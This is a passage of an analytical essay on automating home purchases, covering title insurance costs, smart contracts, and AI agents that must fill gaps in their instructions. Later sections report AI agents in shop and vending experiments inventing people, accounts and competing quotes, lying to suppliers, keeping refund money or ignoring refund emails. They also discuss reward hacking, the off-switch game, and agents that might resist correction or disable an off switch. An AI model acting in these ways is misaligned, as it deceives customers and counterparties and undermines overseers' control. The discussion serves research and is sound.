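Title insurers charge a lot relative to what they pay in claims. In 2025 they wrote $18.6 billion in premiums, according to NAIC's *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026). They earned an average of $1,367 per policy and paid $51 per policy in claims and the cost of handling them. Losses for the year were 4.4 percent of premiums, compared with 66.5 percent for insurers of cars, homes and businesses. The industry's own figures, from ALTA (2026), are similar, at $18.5 billion in premiums and just over $667 million in claims paid, or about 3.6 percent.

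Insurers reply that they prevent losses instead of paying for them. First American's *Title Insurance Protects the Critical Infrastructure* (2026) calls low claims "a feature, not a bug", since title companies find and cure defects before they issue a policy. In the survey of 449 professionals, nearly 60 percent of transactions needed three to five title issues cleared before closing, and 59 percent of respondents said getting releases for old mortgages was the hardest part of the work. In a letter to a congressional committee, ALTA says nearly 70 cents of each premium dollar goes into work before closing.

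Much of this is plausible. InsuranceNewsNet's *Independent analysis finds average title insurance claim cost for fraud and forgery* cites an industry study that put the work at about 22 hours for a standard closing and 45 for a difficult one. At a hypothetical labour cost of $50 an hour, 22 hours would cost $1,100, most of an average premium. However, customers often pay a separate fee for the closing. The "issues" in the survey may also include routine ones, since more than 90 percent of transactions involve paying off an ordinary mortgage. First American estimates that the industry's work on property records reduces risk exposure by $600 billion to $900 billion a year, but exposure is the value at stake and may be far larger than the losses that would occur.

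If 70 cents of each dollar pays for work before closing and about 4 cents covers claims, some 26 cents remain for selling, overheads, tax and profit. Title insurers earned a 22.2 percent return on their surplus, the capital they hold beyond their liabilities, compared with 12.6 percent for property and casualty insurers. In 2025, title agents received 72.6 percent of title insurers' operating expenses, either as payments or as the share of premiums they kept. NAIC's figures do not separate what agents earn for searching from what they earn for bringing in customers.

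Buyers have little influence on the price of title insurance, because they rarely purchase it and lenders require it. PropertyCasualty360's *GAO Calls for Greater Title Co. Regulation* (2007) reports that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) said that year that industry practices raised questions about competition and whether prices were reasonable. An earlier GAO report mentioned one consumer advocate's idea of making lenders pay for the policies that protect them, which would shift the bill to bulk buyers. Regulation can also give the industry less reason to cut expenses, if the regulator allows for those expenses when setting rates. The Texas Department of Insurance says it looks mostly at expenses and profit when it sets rates, because losses are so low.

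Refinancing is a promising place for a fixed rule. It happens constantly, and there is less to check because the owner stays the same and somebody searched the title when the owner bought the house. Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages, has been testing automated title checks for low-risk refinances. An opinion article, RealClearMarkets' *Title Insurers Stand In the Way of More Affordable Housing* (2025), puts the possible saving at up to $2.19 billion, and $1,629 per loan. First American objects that refinances still carry meaningful title risk and that waiving insurance passes the risk to homeowners, lenders and taxpayers. The objection has some force because a fraudster can refinance a house that belongs to someone else, and NAIC (2026) has added fraud and forgery in refinance claims to its list of topics. But it is a reason to check the borrower's identity carefully,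 which would not require a full title search each time.

### Where automatic settlement works well

Simultaneous exchange is one of the oldest protections against a dishonest trading partner, and automatic systems are very good at it. In June 1974 German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, during the working day. Other banks had already paid it German marks, but it had not yet paid them the dollars it owed in New York. A fixed price or a carefully drafted contract would not have protected them, because they had to pay hours before they were due to be paid.

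Systems that exchange both sides of a trade at once remove this danger. When a bank sells US government bonds through the Federal Reserve's Fedwire Securities Service, the system moves the bonds to the buyer's account and the money to the seller's in a single step. If the seller does not have the bonds, neither moves. Nobody at the Federal Reserve has to decide whether the seller has delivered, because the same system records who owns the bonds and who has the money.

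An ordinary swap on a blockchain works in much the same way. Uniswap, an exchange made of smart contracts on Ethereum, popularised a simple method. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ether and 3,000,000 USDC, the dollar-backed currency. The program keeps the product of the two amounts constant, so

*1,000 × 3,000,000 = 1,001 × (3,000,000 − payment).*

Someone who adds 1 ether therefore receives about 2,997 USDC, before the pool's fee. The program calculates the price from the pool's own contents, so it needs no oracle. The trader also sets a minimum, say 2,980 USDC. If other trades have moved the price below that, the program cancels the whole exchange and the trader loses only the network's fee. But if the trader sets the minimum at zero, the program will carry out even a terrible trade, whereas a human broker might have telephoned first.

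Each system can verify every condition from its own records and holds both assets, so it can deliver both as promised. The trades are also frequent, which spreads the cost of writing and testing the rules, and each is usually small relative to what the parties own. A Fedwire transfer can reach $50 million, but that is routine for a large bank. A house sale has none of these features. The roof and the deed are outside the program, a family may go through the process only two or three times, and $400,000 may be most of what it will ever own.

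Some parts of the sale require no judgment, however, such as paying the old bank $150,000 once the deed is on record and someone has confirmed the bank's account number.

### Tied to the mast

In *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, Raskin (2017) sees the removal of discretion as the main attraction of smart contracts, saying that automation ensures performance "by excising human discretion from contract execution". He compares the parties to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He calls a smart contract "strong" if changing it would be prohibitively expensive and "weak" if a court could alter it fairly easily.

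One of his examples is the 1898 American case *Ricketts v. Scothorn*. A grandfather promised his granddaughter money, and she gave up her job. After he died, his executor refused to pay, and she had to sue to collect. With a strong smart contract, the grandfather could have bound his executor in advance, which is the kind of commitment that Kydland and Prescott's government lacks.

Another example is the starter interrupter, a device that lets a lender stop a borrower's car from starting after a missed payment. By one estimate, more than two million American cars had one. Lenders who can recover their money more easily may charge lower interest. The lender usually decides when to use the device. Raskin suggests giving that decision to a program that checks a blockchain for the payment, which would protect the borrower from a lender who acted on a whim.

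But the existing devices already need exceptions. They cannot stop a car that is running, and lenders can give borrowers emergency codes. An Arkansas bankruptcy court ruled that a device violated the legal freeze on debt collection because it interfered with a bankrupt woman's normal use of her car. Raskin thinks programmers can add such exceptions, or have the program check an official database for changes in the law. He accepts that a program, unlike American courts, cannot recognise performance that is imperfect but good enough. He says people who need discretion can build some in or not use a smart contract.

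Sklaroff (2017), in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, thinks contracting parties need flexibility more often than smart-contract enthusiasts suppose. A business hiring a sales agent can ask for "commercially reasonable efforts" and let a court decide what that meant if there is a dispute. Like Howell and Potgieter, Sklaroff doubts that the parties can define every future state at the start, especially in a volatile market. A program also prevents them from overlooking a breach or changing the terms informally.

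Sklaroff's historical comparison is electronic data interchange, a technology from around 1970 that let companies' computers exchange orders and invoices. It made routine ordering faster, though it never replaced ordinary contracts as some enthusiasts had expected it to, and in four decades it produced no reported lawsuit. One explanation is that precise electronic orders left little to argue about, which would support Raskin. Sklaroff prefers the explanation that companies built these systems with partners they already trusted, and that managers could still change an order or make a concession. Both could be true, since automation handled the routine orders and people handled the exceptions.

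A dispute between two blockchain companies fits Raskin's argument less well. R3 agreed to help Ripple develop its business in return for an option to buy 5 billion units of Ripple's currency, XRP, at $0.0085 each. By September 2017 the price was about $0.20, so the option was worth roughly $1 billion. Ripple said R3 had not done its part, R3 said Ripple had no right to cancel, and they sued each other. A smart contract would have let R3 take the currency at once, whether or not it had helped. Sklaroff doubts that Ripple would have signed one, because R3's duties included negotiating "in good faith", which no program could check.

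Another of Sklaroff's examples is less convincing. A seller ships poor goods and offers the buyer 60 extra days to pay to make amends. With a paper contract, the two can agree to this in minutes, whereas an unalterable program would need a new contract or a clause written in advance for the problem. But a programmer could let the seller extend any deadline, without having to predict the reason. Buyers already do something similar when they waive defects in the documents presented under a letter of credit.

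But that power also creates a form of the hold-up problem. A large customer can threaten to take its next order elsewhere unless the seller grants the 60 days. A seller whose program does not allow extensions can truthfully reply that it cannot grant one.

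## How an AI agent fills the gaps in its instructions

An AI agent, unlike a program that cannot extend a deadline, works from a few sentences of ordinary language that leave most things open. "Close the purchase by 30 June, for no more than $400,000" does not cover a leaking roof, an old mortgage or a fire. The agent has to fill in the rest from its training and the documents it can read, or by asking.

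### Contracts and reward functions

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares gaps like these with the gaps in contracts. The paper is about the reward function, the score used in training to teach an AI system which actions are good. Designers can only score what they have thought of. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system with points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to spin in circles around the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

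Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such errors are routine and largely unavoidable, and they pair the reasons with those that economists give for incomplete contracts:

| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every event | Designers overlook harmful side effects |
| Thinking and drafting cost money | Design and engineering cost money |
| Nobody can describe a fact clearly, or prove it to a court | No known method can teach the system the goal |
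| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | The designers expect a third party to fill the gap |
| One side gains by leaving something out | Designers hide information from the system on purpose, or the system protects its current reward |

The items in the last pair match least closely, since designers do not bargain with a machine over its reward. But designers sometimes withhold information in training so that a system handles new data better, and a more powerful system might withhold information from them to keep its reward from changing.

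The comparison also suggests that rewarding only the measured part of a job can distort how it is done. Economists have argued that schools should not pay teachers by test scores, because teachers would then neglect skills that tests don't measure. A garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary ones. A developer who scored a home-buying agent on how many purchases it closed on time could expect it to give too little attention to doubts about the title, which are much harder to score.

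### The robot and the vase

Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and somebody later puts a vase in its path. The robot's reward covers only boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A person hired at a fixed price per box would walk around the vase, even though the contract does not mention vases either.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to the implied terms that law and custom add to a person's contract. A worker who broke the vase might lose the job, have to pay for the vase, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Employer and worker both know this before they agree, so they can safely sign a short contract. The implied terms also protect the worker, who would not have to finish the job if the employer locked the door.

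They want a robot that can predict whether the people around it would condemn an action, and that counts this condemnation against the action. They think listing all the customs it should follow is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Even "don't break things" has exceptions, since a robot carrying equipment to badly injured patients should break a vase that is in its way, unless the patients believe that breaking that vase would anger the gods.

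Part of this problem looks easier now than it did in 2018. Today's agents are built on language models trained on large amounts of text, including court decisions and contracts, so an agent would probably recognise that a vase is fragile and that buyers do not usually want to close on a house that has burnt down. But an agent that recognises a custom may still give it little weight if its training mostly rewarded finishing tasks.

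### Does the agent share the buyer's goal?

Economists assume that human agents have their own interests, so a principal has to pay or threaten them to act as it wishes. An escrow officer, for example, wants a salary and might be tempted to steal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI agent should in principle be different, because its designers choose its goal and can give it the same goal they have.

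They think the difference narrows in practice because the designers can write down only an approximation of their goal. Once training starts, the system pursues that approximation, even when doing so harms something the designers value. They call such a system "weakly strategic", and the boat that never finished its race is a simple example. A "strongly strategic" system would also resist correction, for example by manipulating people or evading shutdown. They are unsure whether such a system will develop, but think the weak form arises wherever the written reward differs from the real goal.

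One of their more speculative suggestions is to treat an agent's willingness to ask for help as a sign that its goals match the principal's. A well-matched agent should lose little by asking, since the principal would usually choose what it was going to do anyway, while a badly matched agent should lose more. But they warn that counting questions is not enough, because a badly matched agent could ask about the groceries every week and never about the wire transfers.

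### Who decides when the buyer clicks "approve"

Requiring the buyer's approval for every important step may not keep the buyer in charge. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss can always overrule a subordinate. But if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, the boss does better to accept the recommendation than to guess.

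In their model, the boss learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. The boss's favourite option is worth *B* to the boss, and the subordinate's favourite is worth a fraction *α* of that on average. A boss with formal authority therefore expects

*E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of learning.*

Suppose a home buyer is well informed about one decision in ten, the agent about nine in ten, and *α* is 0.8. The buyer then makes 10 percent of the decisions and the agent effectively makes 81 percent. In the remaining 9 percent, neither knows enough to act. The buyer could overrule the agent on any decision. Overall, the buyer gets about 75 percent of the value that perfect choices would bring.

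Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to the subordinate. Company directors who first see the annual report when they have to approve it can do little but approve it. Compound's voters had formal authority over Proposal 62, and they approved its faulty code without a vote against. Likewise, a buyer who gets the message "Approve wire of $400,000 to account ending 4417?" on the day of closing can check the amount but can't judge the account number. The buyer could make a more informed decision if the message also showed where the account number came from, whether it had changed, and the title company's phone number from the original file.

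In the model, a boss sometimes gains by staying ignorant, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this may matter for advanced AI, whose incentive to share information could depend on what people would do with it. For a present-day agent sending $400,000, the buyer's ignorance seems the greater danger.

### After the fire

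If the house burns down before closing, a smart contract completes the sale anyway, or stops if an oracle has failed to report, whereas an escrow holder waits for joint instructions from the buyer and seller.

An AI agent working for the buyer could also pay or wait, or it could read the purchase contract to find out who bears the risk, call the insurer, offer the seller $150,000 for the land, or cancel. Each is a reasonable attempt to do what the buyer probably wants, and the agent could do most of them in minutes, even at three in the morning. Such quick help would have been useful to MakerDAO's vault owners during the ten-minute auctions of March 2020. But the buyer may have loved the house for its garden and still want the land at full price, or may want nothing more to do with the property. An offer of $150,000 would be a new decision that nobody had authorised, even though it falls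 within the $400,000 limit.

### When to ask

The agent could simply ask about everything, but then the buyer might as well do the work. Suppose the agent's reading of its instructions is wrong with probability *q*, a wrong reading would cost *L*, and asking costs *c* in time and delay. If the answer is always right, the agent should ask when

*q × L > c.*

Suppose a cash buyer has an agent wire the whole purchase price, and a family has the same agent order its groceries. In both cases the agent has a 2 percent chance of misreading what the principal wants, and a mistake wastes all the money.

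| | Chance of error (*q*) | Loss (*L*) | Expected loss (*qL*) | Cost of asking (*c*) | Decision | Ask if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House wire | 2% | $400,000 | $8,000 | $50 | Ask | 1 in 8,000 |
| Groceries | 2% | $30 | $0.60 | $2 | Act | 1 in 15 |

With the same doubt, the agent should ask about the wire but not about the groceries. Anything that makes a mistake easier to undo reduces *L*, so the agent has even less reason to ask if it can return the groceries. Repetition increases *L*. If the agent would repeat the same misreading every week for a year before anyone noticed, the loss would be $1,560 and the expected loss $31.20, so it should spend the $2 to ask once at the beginning.

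### When asking doesn't work

The rule assumes that the buyer is available. Suppose the buyer is on a long flight when the money is due, and missing the deadline would forfeit the $10,000 deposit. Waiting would cost $10,000 and sending the money would cost $8,000 on average, so by that comparison the agent should send it. Many buyers would still rather wait, because a one in 50 chance of losing $400,000 could ruin a family, while losing the deposit probably would not. The rule doesn't account for how badly a loss would hurt a particular person. The agent may also have another option, such as asking the seller for one more day or calling the title company to check the account number.

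The buyer may also be wrong. A buyer who has read a criminal's forged email with new bank details will confirm the criminal's account number. If the buyer catches only a fraction *r* of mistakes, asking is worth *r × q × L*. For the wire, that still exceeds $50 if the buyer catches more than one mistake in 160, so even an inattentive buyer is worth asking. But asking someone with separate information, in this case the title company, is worth far more.

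*q* is the hardest number to know, because the agent has to estimate its own chance of being wrong, and a good forgery makes the wrong account look right. If a forged email lowers the agent's estimate to one in 10,000, the expected loss appears to be only $40, and the agent sends the money without asking, even though the true chance of error might be nearly 100 percent. Testing doesn't easily solve this, because an agent would have to handle about 24,000 similar wires without a mistake before anyone could be 95 percent confident that its error rate was below one in 8,000, and criminals would switch to forgeries that weren't in the test. Having the agent ask about every large or irreversible payment, however sure it seems, is safer and costs $50 each time.

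### The off-switch game

The ask-or-act rule is closely related to a model of when a machine would let a person turn it off. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed, a robot that is uncertain what a human wants can do one of three things:

1. Act at once, bypassing the human.
2. Propose the action and wait, so that the human can allow it or switch the robot off.
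3. Switch itself off, which is worth zero.

The robot aims to benefit the human. Suppose that closing correctly is worth $30,000 to the buyer, and that the wire has the usual 2 percent chance of being misdirected, which would lose $400,000. Acting at once is worth 0.98 × $30,000 − 0.02 × $400,000, or $21,400. If the buyer always decides correctly, waiting is worth $29,400, because the buyer stops the bad wire. The difference is $8,000, the same *q × L* as before, so the ask-or-act rule is this game with a cost added for asking.

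Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does better by deferring if it thinks its action could turn out either good or bad. The result changes when the human makes mistakes. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. In the house sale, if the buyer stops every bad wire but also blocks more than 27 percent of good ones, the agent does better by acting alone. If the agent thinks its chance of error is only one in 1,000, acting alone looks better once the buyer blocks more than about 1.3 percent of good wires. A completely certain robot would defer only to a human who never erred. An overconfident agent will therefore see little value in supervision when it most needs it.

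For a robot whose estimates follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*, they express the gain from waiting as

*σ² × (how sharply the human's approval rises with the value of the action) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess).*

The first part grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's good judgement, and the second grows with the robot's confidence in its own choice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

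Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, so designers cannot fix the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn only from the human. If it could learn in other ways, they note, it might have reason to disable its off switch, gather information and then decide for itself. Almost any agent handling a house sale can learn from other sources, such as the contract, the title report and the buyer's email.

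### What developers instruct their models to do

AI companies now publish documents that describe when their models should act, ask or decline. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users. If two of the fixed rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

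For longer tasks, the 2025 version requires the agent and user to agree on a "scope of autonomy" that sets which goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must pause for approval. The scope also has a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new one. The agent may not go beyond the scope even if that seems to be in the user's interest. An agent with a limit of $400,000 would therefore have to ask before paying $400,500 to save the sale, as would an escrow holder, for a similar reason.

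Within the scope, the agent should prefer actions it can reverse and be especially careful to ask when a mistake would be serious. An agent told to clean up an inbox might archive old emails instead of deleting them. It should also avoid trivial questions, because users who have to confirm everything may start confirming automatically, which makes their answers less reliable. Together, these provisions state the ask-or-act rule in words.

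The 2025 version also gives text from emails and web pages no authority by default, so the agent should not follow a forged email that reads "send the money to this account instead." But the agent has to get the account number from some document, so the email could still mislead it about what the number is.

OpenAI replaced this version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version adds guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar".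 In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. An example of a difficult case would be deciding whether a patched roof counts as repaired.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that it relies more on principles and reasons than its predecessor, though it keeps some absolute bans, such as on helping to make biological weapons. In new situations, Anthropic wants Claude "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules," according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's Constitution in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that a model is more likely to go wrong on a request its instructions don't cover, and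 that reasons are easier to apply to unfamiliar tasks.

Under the constitution, Claude should also not take high-stakes actions that the people it works for have forbidden or would forbid if asked. It should look for ways to keep working without constant interruptions, but the moment before a destructive step is usually the best time to pause for confirmation. It should raise doubts about a task before starting, since a half-finished job can do more harm than either finishing or refusing. In a house sale, that would mean questioning the title report before the buyer's money leaves the bank. The "would forbid if asked" test takes none of people's time, but the agent has to predict their answer, so the test is only as reliable as the agent's estimate of *q*.

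OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and so needs interpretation and rulings. OpenAI can issue a ruling by revising the text, but until then the model has to interpret the existing text. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the company keeps formal authority over the gaps, while the model often has real authority. OpenAI also says its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation and can teach unintended lessons. Researchers therefore have to study experiments and incidents to learn how agents behave when their instructions don't cover a case.

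### Borrowing from the law

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted machines that could consult law and custom as people do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) groups attempts to do this with law into three approaches. Developers can train AI systems to obey legal rules, to interpret unclear instructions with the methods judges use, or to work within structures the law has developed for relationships of trust.

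The third approach fits transaction agents best. The law of agency limits what an agent may do for a principal and sometimes requires the agent to ask for clarification. Kolt and colleagues suggest testing whether AI assistants that handle money exceed their authority in unfamiliar settings, and how often they ask for clarification. The researchers would also require assistants to disclose conflicts of interest, such as a commission the developer earns from a title company the assistant recommends.

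One objection is that law is often ambiguous and contested. The reply is that any instructions in ordinary language are too, and that courts at least have established ways of dealing with this. That reply is weaker for an agent with only one principal, because a judge who interprets "repair the roof" hears both sides, while the buyer's agent would be interpreting it for the buyer.

Law also permits much that people would object to, so Kolt and colleagues present it as a minimum standard. The Summit case shows how low that minimum can be, since the title company acted lawfully when it paid a lender that it knew had transferred the loan. Strict obedience can also be harmful, as when a self-driving car keeps to the speed limit in a medical emergency. Legislators usually expect some people to break the law and the police to catch only some of them, so a machine that never broke it would change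 how the law worked. Kolt and colleagues think a well-designed system should refuse to carry out laws that support slavery or genocide, but warn that systems free to choose which laws to obey could erode the rule of law.

An agent may not know whose law applies. The buyer might live in Nevada, the house might be in California, and the agent's servers might be somewhere else. California law probably governs the mortgage from 1988 because the house is there, but Kolt and colleagues expect the choice of law to be complicated when several people in different places are involved.

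The law also works partly through punishment. The worker in the vase example had money, a job and a reputation to lose. Courts do not currently treat an AI system as a legal person that can owe damages, so the loss falls on its user or developer, who may not have known what it was about to do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested giving the system the equivalent of a conscience by having it count predicted public condemnation as a loss. Kolt and colleagues insist that training systems to obey the law should not replace holding people liable for what the systems do.

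Finally, developers have to measure whether an agent obeys the law, and the measurement can go wrong as the boat-racing score did. Agents trained to do well on legal tests may learn to exploit loopholes that the tests miss. Kolt and colleagues recommend having people deliberately look for failures in situations the tests don't cover.

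## What AI agents have done in disputes, with missing parties and in unforeseen states

Researchers have begun to study what agents do when they bargain, buy things and run shops. They have tested disputes most carefully, using repeatable games and simulations. The evidence on unforeseen events comes mainly from a few small businesses that agents managed, and very little evidence bears directly on missing parties.

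### Coded contracts and an AI judge

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models play a board game called CT-Bench. The game tests the dispute case because either player can refuse to do what it agreed to do.

Two players cross a board of 16 coloured squares from one corner to the opposite one, and entering a square costs a chip of its colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so the best possible score is

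*20 + 5 × (16 − 6) = 70.*

On 20 of the 80 boards, neither player can finish without two chips from the other. In the main version of the game, players cannot hand chips over in advance and can only promise to pay for some of each other's later moves. A player can break that promise when the move comes, which saves 5 points but can make the partner lose all 70. This is a form of the hold-up problem. The models were also instructed to be selfish and to cooperate only if they gained by it.

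In some games the players could first negotiate a contract, over at most eight turns. Wyse and colleagues compared two ways of recording who would pay for which squares:

- With a coded contract, an AI judge turned the agreement into a short list of squares and chips. Both players had to confirm the list, and a program then moved the chips automatically. A player who had promised a chip and could not supply it dropped to zero points.
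- With a natural-language contract, the game kept the text of the negotiation. At each move the judge reread it and decided whether the agreement covered that move.

On the boards where the players needed each other, both players reached the goal in 79 percent of games with coded contracts, 61 percent with no contract and 46 percent with natural-language contracts.

The judge does not seem to have caused this. Wyse and colleagues found only three errors among the 1,155 moves that it approved, although that check would not reveal moves it wrongly refused. The two kinds of contract also covered about the same number of squares. The agents differed in what they did afterwards:

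| Per game, on boards where both players need each other | Coded contract | Natural-language contract |
|---|---|---|
| Squares the contract covered | About 2.6 | About 2.6 |
| Further promises that players proposed | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Further promises that players accepted | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Refusals to trade that cited the contract | 74% | 94% |

Each player needed two chips from the other, but the contracts supplied only about 1.3, so the players had to make further deals. Wyse and colleagues think the agents with natural-language contracts relied on them too heavily and wrongly concluded that they needed nothing more.

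That explanation fits the figures, but the two versions differed in more than language. Agents with a coded contract had confirmed a short list, while the others had only a long conversation to look back on. A plain-English list that both players had signed might have worked as well as code, and escrow instructions take roughly that form.

The agents could mislead each other in conversation. In one exchange that Wyse and colleagues reproduce, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 bargained over a board that neither could cross alone. The blue player insisted that it could finish by itself, and the red player believed it and offered a green chip as an extra. The red player had also offered chips for the wrong squares, but the blue player noticed before they agreed.

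Coded contracts helped a great deal when one partner was unreliable. In games between GPT-4.1 and a smaller model, Qwen-3-30B, Qwen broke 96 of its 102 promises when it moved first. It used GPT-4.1's chips to finish and then stopped keeping its promises. GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2 points and Qwen 51.5. Coded contracts raised GPT-4.1's average to 48.5 and Qwen's to 65.2.

In another version of the game, the players could swap chips on the spot. On the boards where they needed each other, players without a contract reached 93 percent of the best possible joint score. A coded contract that split the points for finishing raised this only to 95 percent, and a natural-language contract lowered it to 64 percent. When both sides deliver at the same time, as in a Fedwire transfer, there is little for a contract to enforce.

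All six models date from 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Most games paired a model with a copy of itself, and only GPT-4.1 played each board more than once. When Wyse and colleagues had it play five games per board instead of one, its joint success rate with natural-language contracts changed by 10 percentage points, but the ranking of the contracts stayed the same.

Wyse and colleagues also introduced no unforeseen event. In the main experiment, both players could see the whole board, and nothing on it changed after they signed. Wyse and colleagues accept that coded contracts may do worse when people cannot foresee every outcome. Their result therefore supports using code to move money between two accounts, but provides little evidence for using it to enforce a clause such as "repair the roof".

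### Customers who want their money back

A refund request is a simpler dispute, but the shopkeeper who decides it is also a party to it and holds the money. In 2025 Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a fridge, baskets and a tablet for payments. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, nearly all of whom worked for Anthropic.

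Claudius lost money, largely because it gave in to people. It handed out discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted and gave away a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes at a loss. When an employee questioned a 25 percent staff discount in a shop whose customers were almost all staff, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, then offered them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company used newer Claude models and gave Claudius better tools. Claudius could now always see what each item had cost, and could collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.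 The shop began to make money, but Anthropic suspects that it did so despite Cash's management.

Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. A second copy of a model is therefore a poor check on the first.

A fixed procedure helped more, which Anthropic summarized as "bureaucracy matters". Anthropic instructed Claudius to check prices and delivery times before it gave a quote. Customers got higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were more realistic.

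Later Claude models made the opposite mistake in a simulation. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the second version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, but scores a model only by its money at the end. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters".

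A competitive version has several models run rival businesses. Across six runs in 2026, Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and computing effort, with no clear penalty. But GPT-5.6 Sol won, so refusing refunds was not necessary for success.

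The score counts a refund only as a loss, so Opus 5's behaviour resembles that of the boat-racing system. This behaviour does not show that a home buyer's agent would ignore a valid claim, because the buyer would presumably not tell it to maximise money at any cost. But a buyer might have to deal with a seller's agent that had such a target.

Models have not improved steadily on this kind of test. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no deception by that model, though the model still joined price cartels and earned less than its predecessors. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that a newer Claude model had lied to a supplier about a competitor's lower price. Opus 5 also invented competing quotes, and it broke 11 truces with rival businesses, while the GPT model broke two. The invented quotes are better evidence of dishonesty than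 the broken truces, since some of those truces were agreements to fix prices and customers may have gained when they collapsed.

### People who did not exist

None of these studies reports what an agent does when someone whose signature it needs has died or vanished. The closest evidence is about agents that made up people.

For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. In March 2025 it described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another supplier. It then claimed to have signed the original contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It recovered after recording a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that had never happened.

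Anthropic does not know what triggered this. Sonnet 3.7 is an old model, and the account of the shop's second phase mentions no further invented suppliers. But the tendency had not disappeared entirely by December 2025. That month, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 was arranging an outing with an employee's dog and falsely said its reply was late because it had been moving house.

A smart contract that needs a vanished lender's signature stops, and everyone can see that it has stopped. An agent that needs a release of the 1988 mortgage could instead report that it had received one from a successor bank that does not exist. In a house sale, the title company would ask to see the document and would probably catch the false report, but such a report could do more damage where nobody checks.

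Vending-Bench comes a little closer to the problem of an absent principal. In the competitive version, agents could write to management, but every message got the same automatic reply that someone "may or may not" act on the report, and nobody ever did. With no responsive manager for comparison, it is unclear whether the models would have behaved better if someone had answered. The failed deliveries in Vending-Bench 2 could also show how an agent copes when a supplier fails to deliver, but the final bank balance doesn't separate that skill from the others.

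A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could give an agent the old mortgage, a dead telephone number for the lender and a closing date, and record whether it found the legal procedure for missing lenders, asked the buyer or made something up.

### Situations nobody had planned for

Claudius met several unforeseen states in its second phase. An engineer asked whether it would fix a price now for a large amount of onions in January. Cash, the chief executive, proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions in January, and the two sides would settle the difference in price. If onions then cost $0.80, the shop would owe

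*400 × (0.80 − 0.65) = $60.*

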